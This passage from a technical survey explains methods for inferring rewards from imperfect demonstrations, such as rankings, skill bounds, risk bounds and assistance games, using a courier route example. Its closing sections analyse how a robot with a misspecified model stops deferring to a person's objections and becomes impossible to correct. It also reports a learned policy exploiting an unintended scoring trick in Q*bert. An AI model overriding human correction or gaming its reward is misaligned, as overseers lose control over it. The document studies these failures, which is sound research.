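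### Learning from rankings

Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, learns a reward from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each state s a reward r̂(s), and the predicted return R̂(τ) of a trajectory τ is the sum of these rewards. For each pair in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the model gives this order the probability

P(τⱼ above τᵢ) = exp R̂(τⱼ) / (exp R̂(τᵢ) + exp R̂(τⱼ)),

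which is the Boltzmann formula with two options. Training minimises the sum of −log P over all the pairs. A reinforcement learning algorithm then optimises the learned reward. T-REX doesn't need to know the demonstrators' actions, and it needs no practice in the environment until this last step.

Suppose a dispatcher ranks the trainee's trip on A first, C second and D third. A beats C only if w is above 1/6, and C beats D only if w is below 4/17, or about 0.235. If w is the only unknown, the loss is smallest at w = 0.204. Route B is best for every w in this range, so the planner takes B, which is 1.4 units better than the trainee's best trip. (It is partly luck that the estimate is so close to 0.2, since a courier with w = 0.23 would have produced the same ranking.)

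The example works because the rankings limit w from above and below. If the dispatcher had ranked only A and C, the loss would keep falling until w reached 1, and the planner would choose A.

#### Results on games and simulated robots

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from a partly trained program and ranked them by true score. They then trained the reward network on thousands of pairs of short clips, without giving it the scores. Each pair was labelled to show which clip came from the higher-ranked demonstration. That clip never started earlier in its demonstration than the other clip did, which encouraged the network to reward progress.

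| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. GAIL beat the average demonstration in only one game, and a version of behaviour cloning did not beat the average in any. The T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower.

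T-REX clearly beat its demonstrations at moving two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the hopper, forward as fast as possible. With a third, the four-legged ant, it did worse than the best demonstration in one of two tests.

Rankings from people are less accurate than rankings by true score. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, their choices agreed with the true scores on 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test on the hopper, it tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of pairs.

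If a demonstrator is improving, the order in which the demonstrations were made can also serve as a ranking. Brown and colleagues ranked the simulated robots' trajectories by when the training program had produced them, and on most tests the results were comparable to those from true rankings. For a new courier, this would mean ranking this month's trips above last month's. The method would fail if she was getting better at something other than what the observer wants to learn, such as fitting personal stops into her trips.

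#### When a learned reward extrapolates

Brown and colleagues compared predicted returns with true returns on trajectories much better than any demonstration. They found that the learner usually outperformed the demonstrator when these returns had a strong positive correlation. The correlation was weaker for the ant task, Hero and Pong. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

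Q*bert is an exception, since the learned reward extrapolated badly but the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues found that the policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which never happened in the demonstrations. So a high score doesn't prove that the method recovered the reward. The condition is also hard to check in practice, because doing so requires the true returns of trajectories better than any the observer has seen.

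### Rankings without a person to make them

D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum published in 2020, generates its own rankings. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method clones the demonstrator's behaviour, adds noise to the cloned policy, ranks the resulting trajectories with less noise above those with more, and trains a reward on them with the same loss as T-REX.

D-REX assumes that noise makes behaviour worse, which is reasonable for a robot that falls over when it moves at random but isn't true of the trainee. A clone that takes A, C and D equally often earns −5.8 on average, while choosing at random among all four routes earns −5.3, because one trip in four is on B. D-REX would therefore rank the worse behaviour higher.

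Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, criticise D-REX on other grounds. They argue that the ranking formula biases its reward estimates, and that the method is fragile when the cloned policy reaches unfamiliar states. Letian Chen, Rohan Paleja and Matthew Gombolay had proposed an alternative in 2021, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR). It works as follows:

1. Run a version of AIRL on the demonstrations to get an initial reward and policy.
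2. Add different amounts of noise η to the policy, and score the resulting trajectories with the initial reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the scores, c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀, where c, k, x₀ and y₀ are the numbers to fit.
4. Train a new reward whose returns match the curve.

SSRR therefore estimates how much performance falls as noise increases, whereas D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. The curve also smooths out the initial reward's errors on individual trajectories, but it can't correct an initial reward that is wrong about the overall trend. If the initial reward implies that the trainee likes tolls, the curve will show performance falling as noise sends the trainee down B more often.

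#### Demonstrators with different styles

SSRR also assumes that all demonstrators have the same style. Two couriers may share an employer's aims while one prefers motorways and the other quiet streets. An observer that pools their trips may mistake this difference in taste for a difference in quality.

Xue and colleagues' method, REPRESENT, gives each style i its own reward,

Rᵢ(s,a) = R₀(s,a) + αᵢ Sᵢ(s,a),

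where R₀ is the reward for the task, which everyone shares, Sᵢ is the reward for style i, and αᵢ is a fixed weight. REPRESENT first runs SSRR's noise procedure separately for each style. It then trains all the rewards together with a loss that has three parts. One part fits the noise curves, another keeps each Sᵢ small so that R₀ explains as much as possible, and the third makes each style's reward score the other styles' demonstrations lower.

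On three simulated robots with two styles each, R₀ correlated with the true reward at 0.93 or more. On the hopper, the correlation was 0.95 for REPRESENT, 0.65 for D-REX and 0.58 for SSRR trained on both styles together. SSRR reached 0.92 to 0.93 when it learned each style separately, which suggests that mixing the styles caused much of its difficulty. Policies trained on R₀ scored 1,692 on the hopper and 3,540 on the half-cheetah, while the demonstrations averaged 1,393 and 1,208.

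Results with human demonstrations were less impressive. Xue and colleagues used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm, moving a kettle by either its body or its handle. The policies trained on the two full rewards scored −122 and −169, barely better than the demonstrations' −123 and −174. The policy trained on R₀ alone did better, at −106. All the tests were in simulation, and REPRESENT requires each demonstration to be labeled by style.

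### Learning from failures

Sometimes an observer knows only that a demonstration failed. Brown and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Kyriacos Shiarlis, João Messias and Shimon Whiteson that adapts maximum entropy IRL to use this information. The method requires a reward that is linear in known features and a label marking each demonstration as a success or a failure. The learner matches the average features of the successes while avoiding those of the failures.

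Suppose the dispatcher labels the trainee's trip on A a success and the other two failures. The success took 10 minutes and cost 4 euros, while the failures averaged 18.5 minutes and 3 euros. Only A matches the success, so the learner takes A. This improves on the trainee's average but not on his best trip. The ranking did better because it also placed C above D, which was the only evidence of a limit on the toll worth paying to save time.

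Failures can still help when successes leave the reward ambiguous. If every successful trip is both quick and free of tolls, a failed trip that was quick but included tolls shows that tolls matter. It may not show how much they matter, and an observer who didn't know about the tolls could blame the failure on something else.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

All these methods need rankings, labels or noise that reliably makes behaviour worse. Beliaev and Pedarsani designed IRLEED to work without prior knowledge of which demonstrators are good. It needs only a record of which demonstrator produced each trajectory.

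The model gives demonstrator i a noise level and a bias. If the shared reward is θ·f(s,a), where f is a list of features and θ their weights, demonstrator i acts as though the reward were (θ + εᵢ)·f(s,a). Her policy is

πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s,a)),

where Qᵢ is the long-run value under her own biased reward, calculated as in maximum causal entropy IRL. A low rationality coefficient βᵢ describes a driver who is erratic, while a large εᵢ describes one who reliably pursues slightly the wrong thing. If every εᵢ is zero and every βᵢ is 1, the model is ordinary maximum entropy IRL.

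IRLEED estimates all these numbers together by maximum likelihood. At each step, it works out the policy that the current estimates predict for each demonstrator and compares that policy's features with those in her recordings. Write gᵢ for the observed features minus the predicted ones. The gradients are

- Σᵢ βᵢ gᵢ for the shared weights θ,
- βᵢ gᵢ for the bias εᵢ,
- (θ + εᵢ)·gᵢ for βᵢ.

The demonstrators with the highest βᵢ therefore influence the shared weights most. The last gradient compares the predicted policy's return with the demonstrator's actual return, both measured under the reward she perceives. If the predicted return is higher, the algorithm lowers βᵢ, its estimate of her reliability.

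#### What separates the shared reward from the biases

The likelihood can't separate θ from εᵢ, because only βᵢ(θ + εᵢ) affects what demonstrator i does. IRLEED could fit the data just as well with a shared reward of zero and each demonstrator's whole reward treated as bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani prevent this by penalizing the squared size of the biases, so the algorithm attributes as much as it can to the shared reward.

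Suppose three equally reliable drivers have fitted weights of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 per minute and agree about tolls. Choosing the smallest biases that explain these weights gives a shared weight of −0.2, their average. This is a sensible estimate if the drivers' biases are unrelated. But if the firm pays all three by the trip, each may hurry more than the firm would like. The estimated shared reward would then include their common bias, even if we added more drivers with the same contract.

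Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward weights maximise the likelihood, but other weights do too. They accept that they can't guarantee recovering the true reward, or even estimating it better than ordinary IRL would.

#### How well IRLEED worked

In a small gridworld, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated groups of five demonstrators with 121 combinations of noise and bias. IRLEED's policies did 30.3 per cent better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL, and the improvement was greatest when demonstrators were precise but biased. In one example, the demonstrators' faults made them visit one corner too often. Maximum entropy IRL overvalued that corner, while IRLEED largely corrected the error. All the simulated demonstrators came from exactly the model that IRLEED assumes, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

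For harder tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani added the noise levels and biases to an existing method, inverse soft-Q learning. On Lunar Lander, with demonstrators who were both noisy and biased, the existing method achieved 68 per cent of the best demonstrator's return and IRLEED achieved 128 per cent. The two methods performed almost equally when the demonstrations were good.

One experiment with IRLEED combined Atari games played by an expert program with games played by people, which were recorded from web browsers with different colours and frame rates. IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Q*bert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for an existing method.

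On the hopper task, Beliaev and Pedarsani mixed one trajectory each from an expert, a partly trained policy and a barely trained one. IRLEED did better on this mixture than the existing method, but it would have done better still if the two non-expert trajectories had been identified and discarded. Outside the gridworld, they measured only how well the policies performed, not how accurately the method recovered the reward.

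### Using bounds on skill

An observer can ask someone who knows how good each demonstrator is instead of estimating it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and young talents. The paper assumes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, each with a known limit ξᵢ on how much worse she is. A reward is feasible if the optimal expert is optimal under it and, from every starting state, each weaker expert i's return is at most ξᵢ below the optimal expert's.

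An optimal demonstrator who always takes B shows only that w is between 0 and 3/8. Two less skilled colleagues narrow that range. One always takes A and is at most 1.5 units worse than the optimal demonstrator. The gap between B and A is 3 − 8w, so w must be at least 0.1875. The other always takes C and is at most 2.5 units worse. The gap between B and C is 10w, so w can't exceed 0.25. The value of a minute must therefore be between 23 and 33 cents, whereas the optimal demonstrator alone allowed anything up to 60 cents.

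In the earlier formula for an optimal demonstrator's feasible set, each action she avoids carries an unknown penalty A(s,a). Poiani and colleagues show that each weaker expert adds linear limits on these penalties:

Σ dᵢ(s,a) A(s,a) ≤ ξᵢ,

where dᵢ is her occupancy measure from a given starting state. The inequality must hold for every starting state. A weaker expert is therefore most informative when she behaves differently from the optimal one but performs nearly as well. If she behaves identically, or if ξᵢ is very large, she adds nothing.

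Poiani and colleagues prove that identifying the smaller set can require more observations than solving the original problem, especially when the weaker experts rarely take some of their actions.

#### Without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has an occupancy measure dₖ, scaled to sum to one, and a declared limit εₖ on her suboptimality. A reward r is feasible if some list of state values v meets the inequality from their test for an optimal demonstrator, which makes v an upper bound on what any policy can earn, and also satisfies

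(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) − Σ dₖ(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ εₖ for every k,

where μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s. This requires demonstrator k to come within εₖ of the bound. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a linear programme can search the set. The rewards are never negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs, which fixes the scale of the limits.

In the courier example, we can remove the driver who takes B. The drivers who take A and C, with limits of 1.5 and 2.5, still restrict w to between 0.1875 and 0.25. Route B is best throughout this range, so two drivers who always choose badly are enough to identify the best route.

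This assumes that only minutes and tolls matter. In Kim and colleagues' theory, every state-action pair can have its own reward. The two drivers then aren't enough, because a reward of ½ for A, ½ for C and nothing for B would make both drivers optimal.

#### When another demonstrator helps

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set of rewards cannot grow. It shrinks exactly when it contains a reward under which the new demonstrator would be suboptimal by more than her declared limit ε′.

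Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees this. Let Z be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the share of the newcomer's occupancy measure that lies elsewhere. The set shrinks if

ε′ < α / Z.

The proof uses a reward of 1/Z on every visited pair and zero elsewhere. This reward makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so it is always in the set, but the newcomer loses α/Z under it. The limit on ε′ can therefore be very small in large problems. If earlier demonstrators visited 400 pairs and the newcomer spends a tenth of her time elsewhere, ε′ must be below 0.00025. This is less strict than it looks, because the rewards sum to one and so individual rewards are also very small.

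If the best policy needs an action that no demonstrator took, the same reward remains in the set and gives that policy a lower score than the demonstrators. So when the reward for each pair can be set freely, the learner can combine good decisions from different people but can't discover one that nobody made. T-REX could find route B for the trainee because the reward's form connected B to routes he had tried.

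#### How close the set gets to the right one

Kim and colleagues measure error as the most that the truly best policy could fall short under any reward left in the set. They call this the gap and prove two bounds on it, both of which assume that the declared limits are true.

The first limit depends on having good demonstrators. Take any weighted mix of them, with occupancy measure d and the same weighted average ε of their declared limits. If d* is the best policy's occupancy measure, then

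gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where the first term sums the absolute differences over all state-action pairs. If the mix takes B on 95 per cent of trips and A on the rest, with an average limit of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12.

The second limit doesn't need anyone to be close to optimal. Suppose that for every bad reward r̃, under which the best policy falls short by more than δ, there are a reward r′ that makes the best policy optimal and a demonstrator k such that

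(r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0, and
k's suboptimality under r′ is between εₖ − δ and εₖ.

Then the gap is at most δ. This is because k's suboptimality under r̃ is the sum of three parts: the best policy's suboptimality under r̃, which is more than δ; the product in the first condition, which is more than zero; and k's suboptimality under r′, which is at least εₖ − δ. The sum is more than εₖ, so r̃ breaks k's limit and can't be in the set.

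The second condition requires nearly exact limits as well as sufficient coverage, although Kim and colleagues say the guarantee needs only sufficient coverage. If the driver on A declared she was at most 5 units worse than the best, her trips would rule out nothing.

#### Choosing a reward and testing it

The feasible set still contains the constant reward, under which everyone is optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a poor baseline policy, such as random choice. An observer who also knows that demonstrator i outperforms demonstrator j by some margin can add this as another linear constraint.

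They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves the walker to another square. In one test, each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal, different from everyone else's, so adding demonstrators increased coverage but not individual skill. In the other, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. The table gives the best policy's average suboptimality under the learned reward, over 20 random maps.

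| What new demonstrators add | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Coverage only | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Coverage and skill | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Coverage and skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved when only coverage increased. With 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal, so the most common behaviour at every portal is wrong.

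The second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required a chain of calls to five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and made incorrect calls to the others. Kim and colleagues trained the model to score answers, then measured how often it scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one. The feasible-set method averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 0.323, worse than the 0.5 that a constant reward would get. The test did not include training a language model to maximise the scores.

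The baseline in both tests was a simple form of maximum entropy IRL that fixes every demonstrator's beta in advance and has no bias terms. The results therefore don't show that declared limits work better than IRLEED's estimates.

Kim and colleagues also construct a case in which T-REX fails. In courier terms, one driver always takes B, two take A on 49 of every 50 trips and B on the remaining one, and a fourth always takes C. The rankings place each of the first three above the fourth. With rewards that sum to one, T-REX gives the whole reward to A, because two comparisons support A and only one supports B. The feasible-set method avoids this if the driver on B has a declared limit of zero. But that limit is extra information, and a ranking of B above A would also have helped T-REX.

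#### When the limits are wrong

The approach depends on limits that are known and true. The driver on A is actually 1.4 units worse than the best. If she claims to be perfect, w must be at least 3/8, and a planner will copy her mistake. A false claim can sometimes be detected because it leaves no feasible reward. For example, if the driver on C truthfully declares a limit of 2.5, w can't exceed 0.25, which contradicts the claim made by the driver on A. However, if both drivers exaggerated and their claims were consistent, the error would go unnoticed.

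Kim and colleagues suggest that an observer who doesn't know the limits should start with generous ones and tighten them gradually while checking performance on validation data. That requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad. It is also odd to ask how far a driver falls short in units of a reward nobody knows. A racing team can measure the difference between two drivers in seconds only because it already knows they are trying to finish first. A dispatcher may find it much easier to say which of two trips was better than to put a number on a driver's shortfall.

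## What should a learner do while it is unsure of the reward?

Suppose the dispatcher confirms that the courier was alert on all four of her trips on A and knew the true times and tolls. That removes the doubt about the demonstrations, the kind that confidence scores, rankings and skill limits address. But w = 0.5 and w = 0.95 both still fit the trips quite well, so the observer remains unsure of the reward.

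Whether this remaining doubt matters depends on the decision. If every w was equally likely beforehand and beta is 1, there is about a 99 per cent chance that A is her best route on the old map. But once the toll on A rises to 8 euros, a planner that keeps sending her down A has a 14 per cent chance of being wrong, because B is better if w is below 7/12.

### How much could a policy lose?

Brown and Niekum measure this risk with samples from Bayesian IRL. A policy's loss is its suboptimality under a given reward. Multiplying a reward by ten would multiply the loss by ten, so they fix the scale by making the absolute values of the reward weights sum to one. Their procedure is:

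1. Draw N rewards from the posterior.
2. Compute the policy's loss under each one.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss in position k, where k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

Here α is the share of the posterior that the bound should cover, and z sets how confident we are that it does (1.645 for 95 per cent). In finance, the loss at level α is called the *value at risk*.

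If the planner keeps the courier on A after the toll rise, it loses 7 − 12w per trip whenever w is below 7/12. The loss is at most 1.1 for 95 per cent of the posterior. With 1,000 samples, k is 961 rather than 950, which typically raises the reported bound to about 1.3. The extra margin allows for the limited number of samples, but its calculation is for independent samples, and successive steps of a random walk are not independent.

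A learner can use the bound to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. In Brown and Niekum's example, a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed requests more demonstrations until its bound is small enough.

Brown and Niekum tested their method on 200 random nine-by-nine grids. With one demonstration, the 95 per cent bound exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98 per cent of trials. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire gave 142.59 with one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. But Syed and Schapire's guarantee doesn't depend on a prior. Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform prior that their method assumed, and a real courier's reward may not come from the observer's prior.

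Doubt about the demonstrations can also affect the bound through beta. When the simulated demonstrator chose actions at random on a fifth of steps, the bounds were reliable for values of beta above 1 and up to 10. With beta at 50, the method treated mistakes as preferences, and its bound was often below the true loss.

The bound can also rank policies. In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum gave the method one demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit another car. The method correctly ranked a safe policy first, a careless one second and one that tried to hit other cars last. A bound based on the largest difference in any feature ranked the safe policy last, because that policy preferred the right-hand lane and the demonstrator had used every lane.

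### Constraints at a chosen level of confidence

Some of what a demonstrator cares about is better represented as a constraint than as a penalty in the reward. If the reward penalizes driving too close to the car in front, a planner may still tailgate on a new map where doing so saves more time, whereas a constraint would forbid tailgating there too.

Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, infer such constraints from demonstrations and let the user choose a confidence level λ. Write φ for the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe. The method represents its uncertainty about φ as a beta distribution, which behaves like a count of examples for and against. It then uses a cautious estimate φ*, chosen so that

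P(φ ≥ φ*) ≥ λ.

A neural network supplies the counts by comparing the trajectory with each demonstration. If the counts are five examples for and none against, φ* at 90 per cent confidence is 0.1^(1/6), or 0.68. It rises to 0.96 with fifty for and none against. So the method forbids a lot when there are few demonstrations, and forbids less as evidence accumulates.

This leads to a test of whether there are enough demonstrations. The user also states how much reward the final policy should earn. If the best policy under the cautious constraint earns less, the method reports that the data are insufficient, and the user can collect more or accept a lower λ. (The same result would appear if no safe policy could earn that much, and then more demonstrations wouldn't help.)

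In simulated robot tasks with λ at 70 per cent, the share of trajectories that broke the true constraint fell below 30 per cent in four tasks out of five. In a walking task with λ at 80 per cent, it fell below 20 per cent, and the reward increased as the number of demonstrations went from 100 to 300. However, λ is the confidence that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one, not a limit on violations. If the inferred constraint is too loose, the policy could break the true one on every trajectory. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee zero violations. They also assume that the reward is already known and that the experts never break the rules.

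### Choosing a route under doubt

The learner often has to act before it can collect more data. Suppose the courier has a new customer and three possible routes. The planner assigns a 90 per cent probability that she is a time-saver (w = 0.6) and a 10 per cent probability that she is a money-saver (w = 0.2). For each type, a route's loss is measured relative to the best route for that type.

| Route | Minutes | Toll (euros) | Loss if w = 0.6 | Loss if w = 0.2 | Average loss | Worst loss | Half of each |
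|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10 | 14 | 0 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 4.51 |
| Motorway | 16 | 7 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.10 | 3.8 | 2.45 |
| Back roads | 25 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.06 | 3.4 | 3.23 |

A planner that maximises the average reward takes the tunnel. This is the best choice if the probabilities are right and only the average result matters, but one time in ten she loses 8.2 units. A planner that minimises the worst loss takes the back roads. One that weights the average and the worst loss equally takes the motorway, as does any planner that puts between 17 and 94 per cent of the weight on the average.

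Minimising the worst loss makes sense when the observer has a set of feasible rewards but no probabilities for them. When the observer has a posterior, this rule can be far too cautious. After the four trips on A, the odds in favour of the time-saver were 534 to 1, yet the worst-case planner would still choose the back roads, which would almost certainly leave her 3.4 units worse off. Under Boltzmann rationality, no amount of evidence would change its choice, because no candidate reward's probability ever falls to zero.

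Value at risk has a different weakness. The tunnel's value at risk is 8.2 at the 95 per cent level but zero at the 85 per cent level, because the measure then ignores the worst 15 per cent of cases. Brown and Niekum mention an alternative, *conditional* value at risk, which averages the losses in the worst cases. A learner that applies it to the worst 5 per cent of cases would choose the back roads when there is a 10 per cent chance that she is a money-saver, but the tunnel at odds of 534 to 1.

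#### Reporting how little the data show

In their work on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss and report that loss as a measure of how uninformative the data are for the task. If the loss is too large, the learner needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies this to estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return that any feasible reward allows, then reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the distance between the two extremes. For the optimal courier who always took A before the toll rise, the extremes are 2.5 units in favour of B and 5 in favour of A. The midpoint is 1.25 in favour of A, with an error of at most 3.75. An observer who picked an arbitrary w from the feasible set could be wrong by up to 7.5.

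In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person, Alice, gives values to a ball, a square and a triangle along a road. From six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL estimated that she preferred one driving policy to another by 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. The true figure was 0.39, but it could have been anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't establish which policy she preferred. An observer who had trusted a single feasible reward would not have known that her preference was still uncertain.

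### Which question to ask

A learner that can ask questions can choose the one whose answer it expects to be most informative. The usual measure of doubt is entropy, written H, which is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and zero when the learner is certain. The expected information from a question is

H(w) − Σ P(answer) · H(w | answer),

which is the doubt now minus the average doubt after hearing the answer.

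Suppose the time-saver and the money-saver are equally likely, and the learner can ask the courier to compare two of her original routes. Her answers follow the Boltzmann formula with beta = 1. If she prefers A to B, the probability that she is a time-saver rises to 81 per cent, and if she prefers B it falls to 15 per cent. On average, her answer leaves 0.66 of the learner's initial 1 bit of uncertainty, a reduction of 0.34 bits. Asking about A and C would reduce it by 0.20 bits, and asking about B and C by only 0.05, because either kind of courier would probably prefer B.

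The most informative question isn't necessarily worth asking. In the choice between the tunnel, the motorway and the back roads, knowing w for certain would save an average of 0.82 units per delivery. Asking her to compare A and B once would save only 0.25, because her answer might be misleading and the planner would change its route only if she said B. If interrupting her is worse than losing 0.25 units and she will make the delivery only once, the planner should take the tunnel without asking. If she will make it every day, the savings soon outweigh the interruption. When every plausible w leads to the same route, no question is worth asking.

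### Asking about neglected features

The expected-information rule needs a list of questions and a model of how people answer them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* starts from the demonstrations instead and looks for features that the person may have neglected. In its example, someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup.

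The model makes the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to

exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) ),

where φᵢ is a feature, θᵢ is how much she cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention she gave it. If βᵢ is zero, θᵢ has no effect on her behaviour, so more demonstrations of the same kind would reveal nothing about it.

A feature usually varies little between demonstrations if people attend to it and a lot if they neglect it. What counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the method first simulates demonstrators who pursue or ignore each feature and records how much that feature varies in each case. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations.

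High variation in a feature can't show whether the person cares about it, so the method uses a language model to judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. This lets the robot ignore the position of a fork, but the judgement comes from general assumptions about people rather than this person's behaviour.

The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on that feature. When it fits the reward, it assigns a high βᵢ to the named feature in the new demonstrations and a low βᵢ to the other features. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

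In simulation, a demonstrator ignored one or two of four features in ten demonstrations, then gave as many as five more demonstrations. The learner generally recovered the reward better when it asked about the features that the method identified than when it asked about random ones. The benefit depended on which feature the demonstrator had ignored. When it was the cup's height above the table, the learned reward was already good before any questions.

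#### What happened with real people

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. Each person tried three conditions, in varying order. The robot either only asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks, in which the neglected feature was the distance to a person or to a laptop. The change in reward is on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories.

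| Condition | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its plan | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the learned reward on average, and its advantage over the other two conditions was statistically significant. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

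The improvement was small and depended largely on how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. Without the special values of βᵢ, the reward in the third condition changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When all three conditions used those values, the differences between them were no longer significant. Using the values is reasonable when the robot has named a feature, because the purpose of the new demonstrations is then known. But the study gives little evidence that the explanations made the demonstrations themselves more informative.

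Some participants also misunderstood the request. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people kept the cup as far away as possible, while others moved it closer than before to show a safe working distance. The experimenters told everyone in advance that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study therefore didn't test whether the method can detect which feature a real person has neglected, or what happens when she doesn't care about the feature the robot names.

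### Assistance games

In ordinary IRL, someone has to program the learner to ask questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the *assistance game*, in which the learner has its own reason to ask. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it.

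The robot's aim is always to maximise the human's reward, and finding out what she wants helps it do so. It doesn't take on her desires as its own. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her rather than to want coffee itself.

The human also has a reason to teach. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the human values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.54, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers that θ is above ½, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, for a total of 49.7 units. If she makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She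 gives up 0.08 units on her own items and gains 1.4 on the robot's.

A robot that expects people to act as if it weren't there would miss this signal. IRL is the robot's best response to people who do act that way, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person and a robot behaving like this don't always do as well together as they could.

The same calculation gives the robot a reason to defer to the courier. Suppose it proposes the tunnel and she can insist on the back roads instead. If she always knows what is best for her, letting her overrule it is worth 0.82 units on average, because she will do so exactly when she is a money-saver. If the robot were certain that she was a time-saver, it would expect to gain nothing from her veto.

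Assistance games are difficult to solve because the robot must plan over everything it might come to believe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to one with a single decision maker and hidden information, which is much easier than the general case but still hard. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that most earlier experiments had about ten possible rewards or fewer, and it uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game in which the human's preferences can change between rounds.

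#### When deference fails

The robot's reason to defer depends on its model of the human. Suppose the courier chooses wrongly between the tunnel and the back roads with probability e. Letting her decide loses 3.88e units on average, so it is better than taking the tunnel only if e is below 21 per cent. If she errs 5 per cent of the time but the robot assumes 30 per cent, it will decide for itself when it should defer to her. If it wrongly assumes that she never errs, it will defer to her even when she is wrong.

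A more serious problem arises when her true reward isn't among the robot's hypotheses. Suppose she is a money-saver who takes route C because the river view is worth 3 units to her, but the robot's hypotheses cover only minutes and tolls. It will propose B. If she insists on C, the robot calculates that C is 2 units worse for her than B if she is a money-saver and 6 units worse if she is a time-saver. Her objection is a mistake under every hypothesis it has, so it expects no benefit from giving way. Watching her for longer would only make it more certain that she is a money-saver.

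Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot can become impossible to correct even when the true reward is among its hypotheses. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. An IRL robot assumes that someone building the other shape would choose the side half the time. If b is its initial probability for the right shape, a block at the side raises that probability to at most

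2b / (1 + b).

When b is below 1/3, this is still less than a half, and the robot finishes the wrong shape. A block on top would also lead to the wrong shape, so nothing she does can prevent the mistake.
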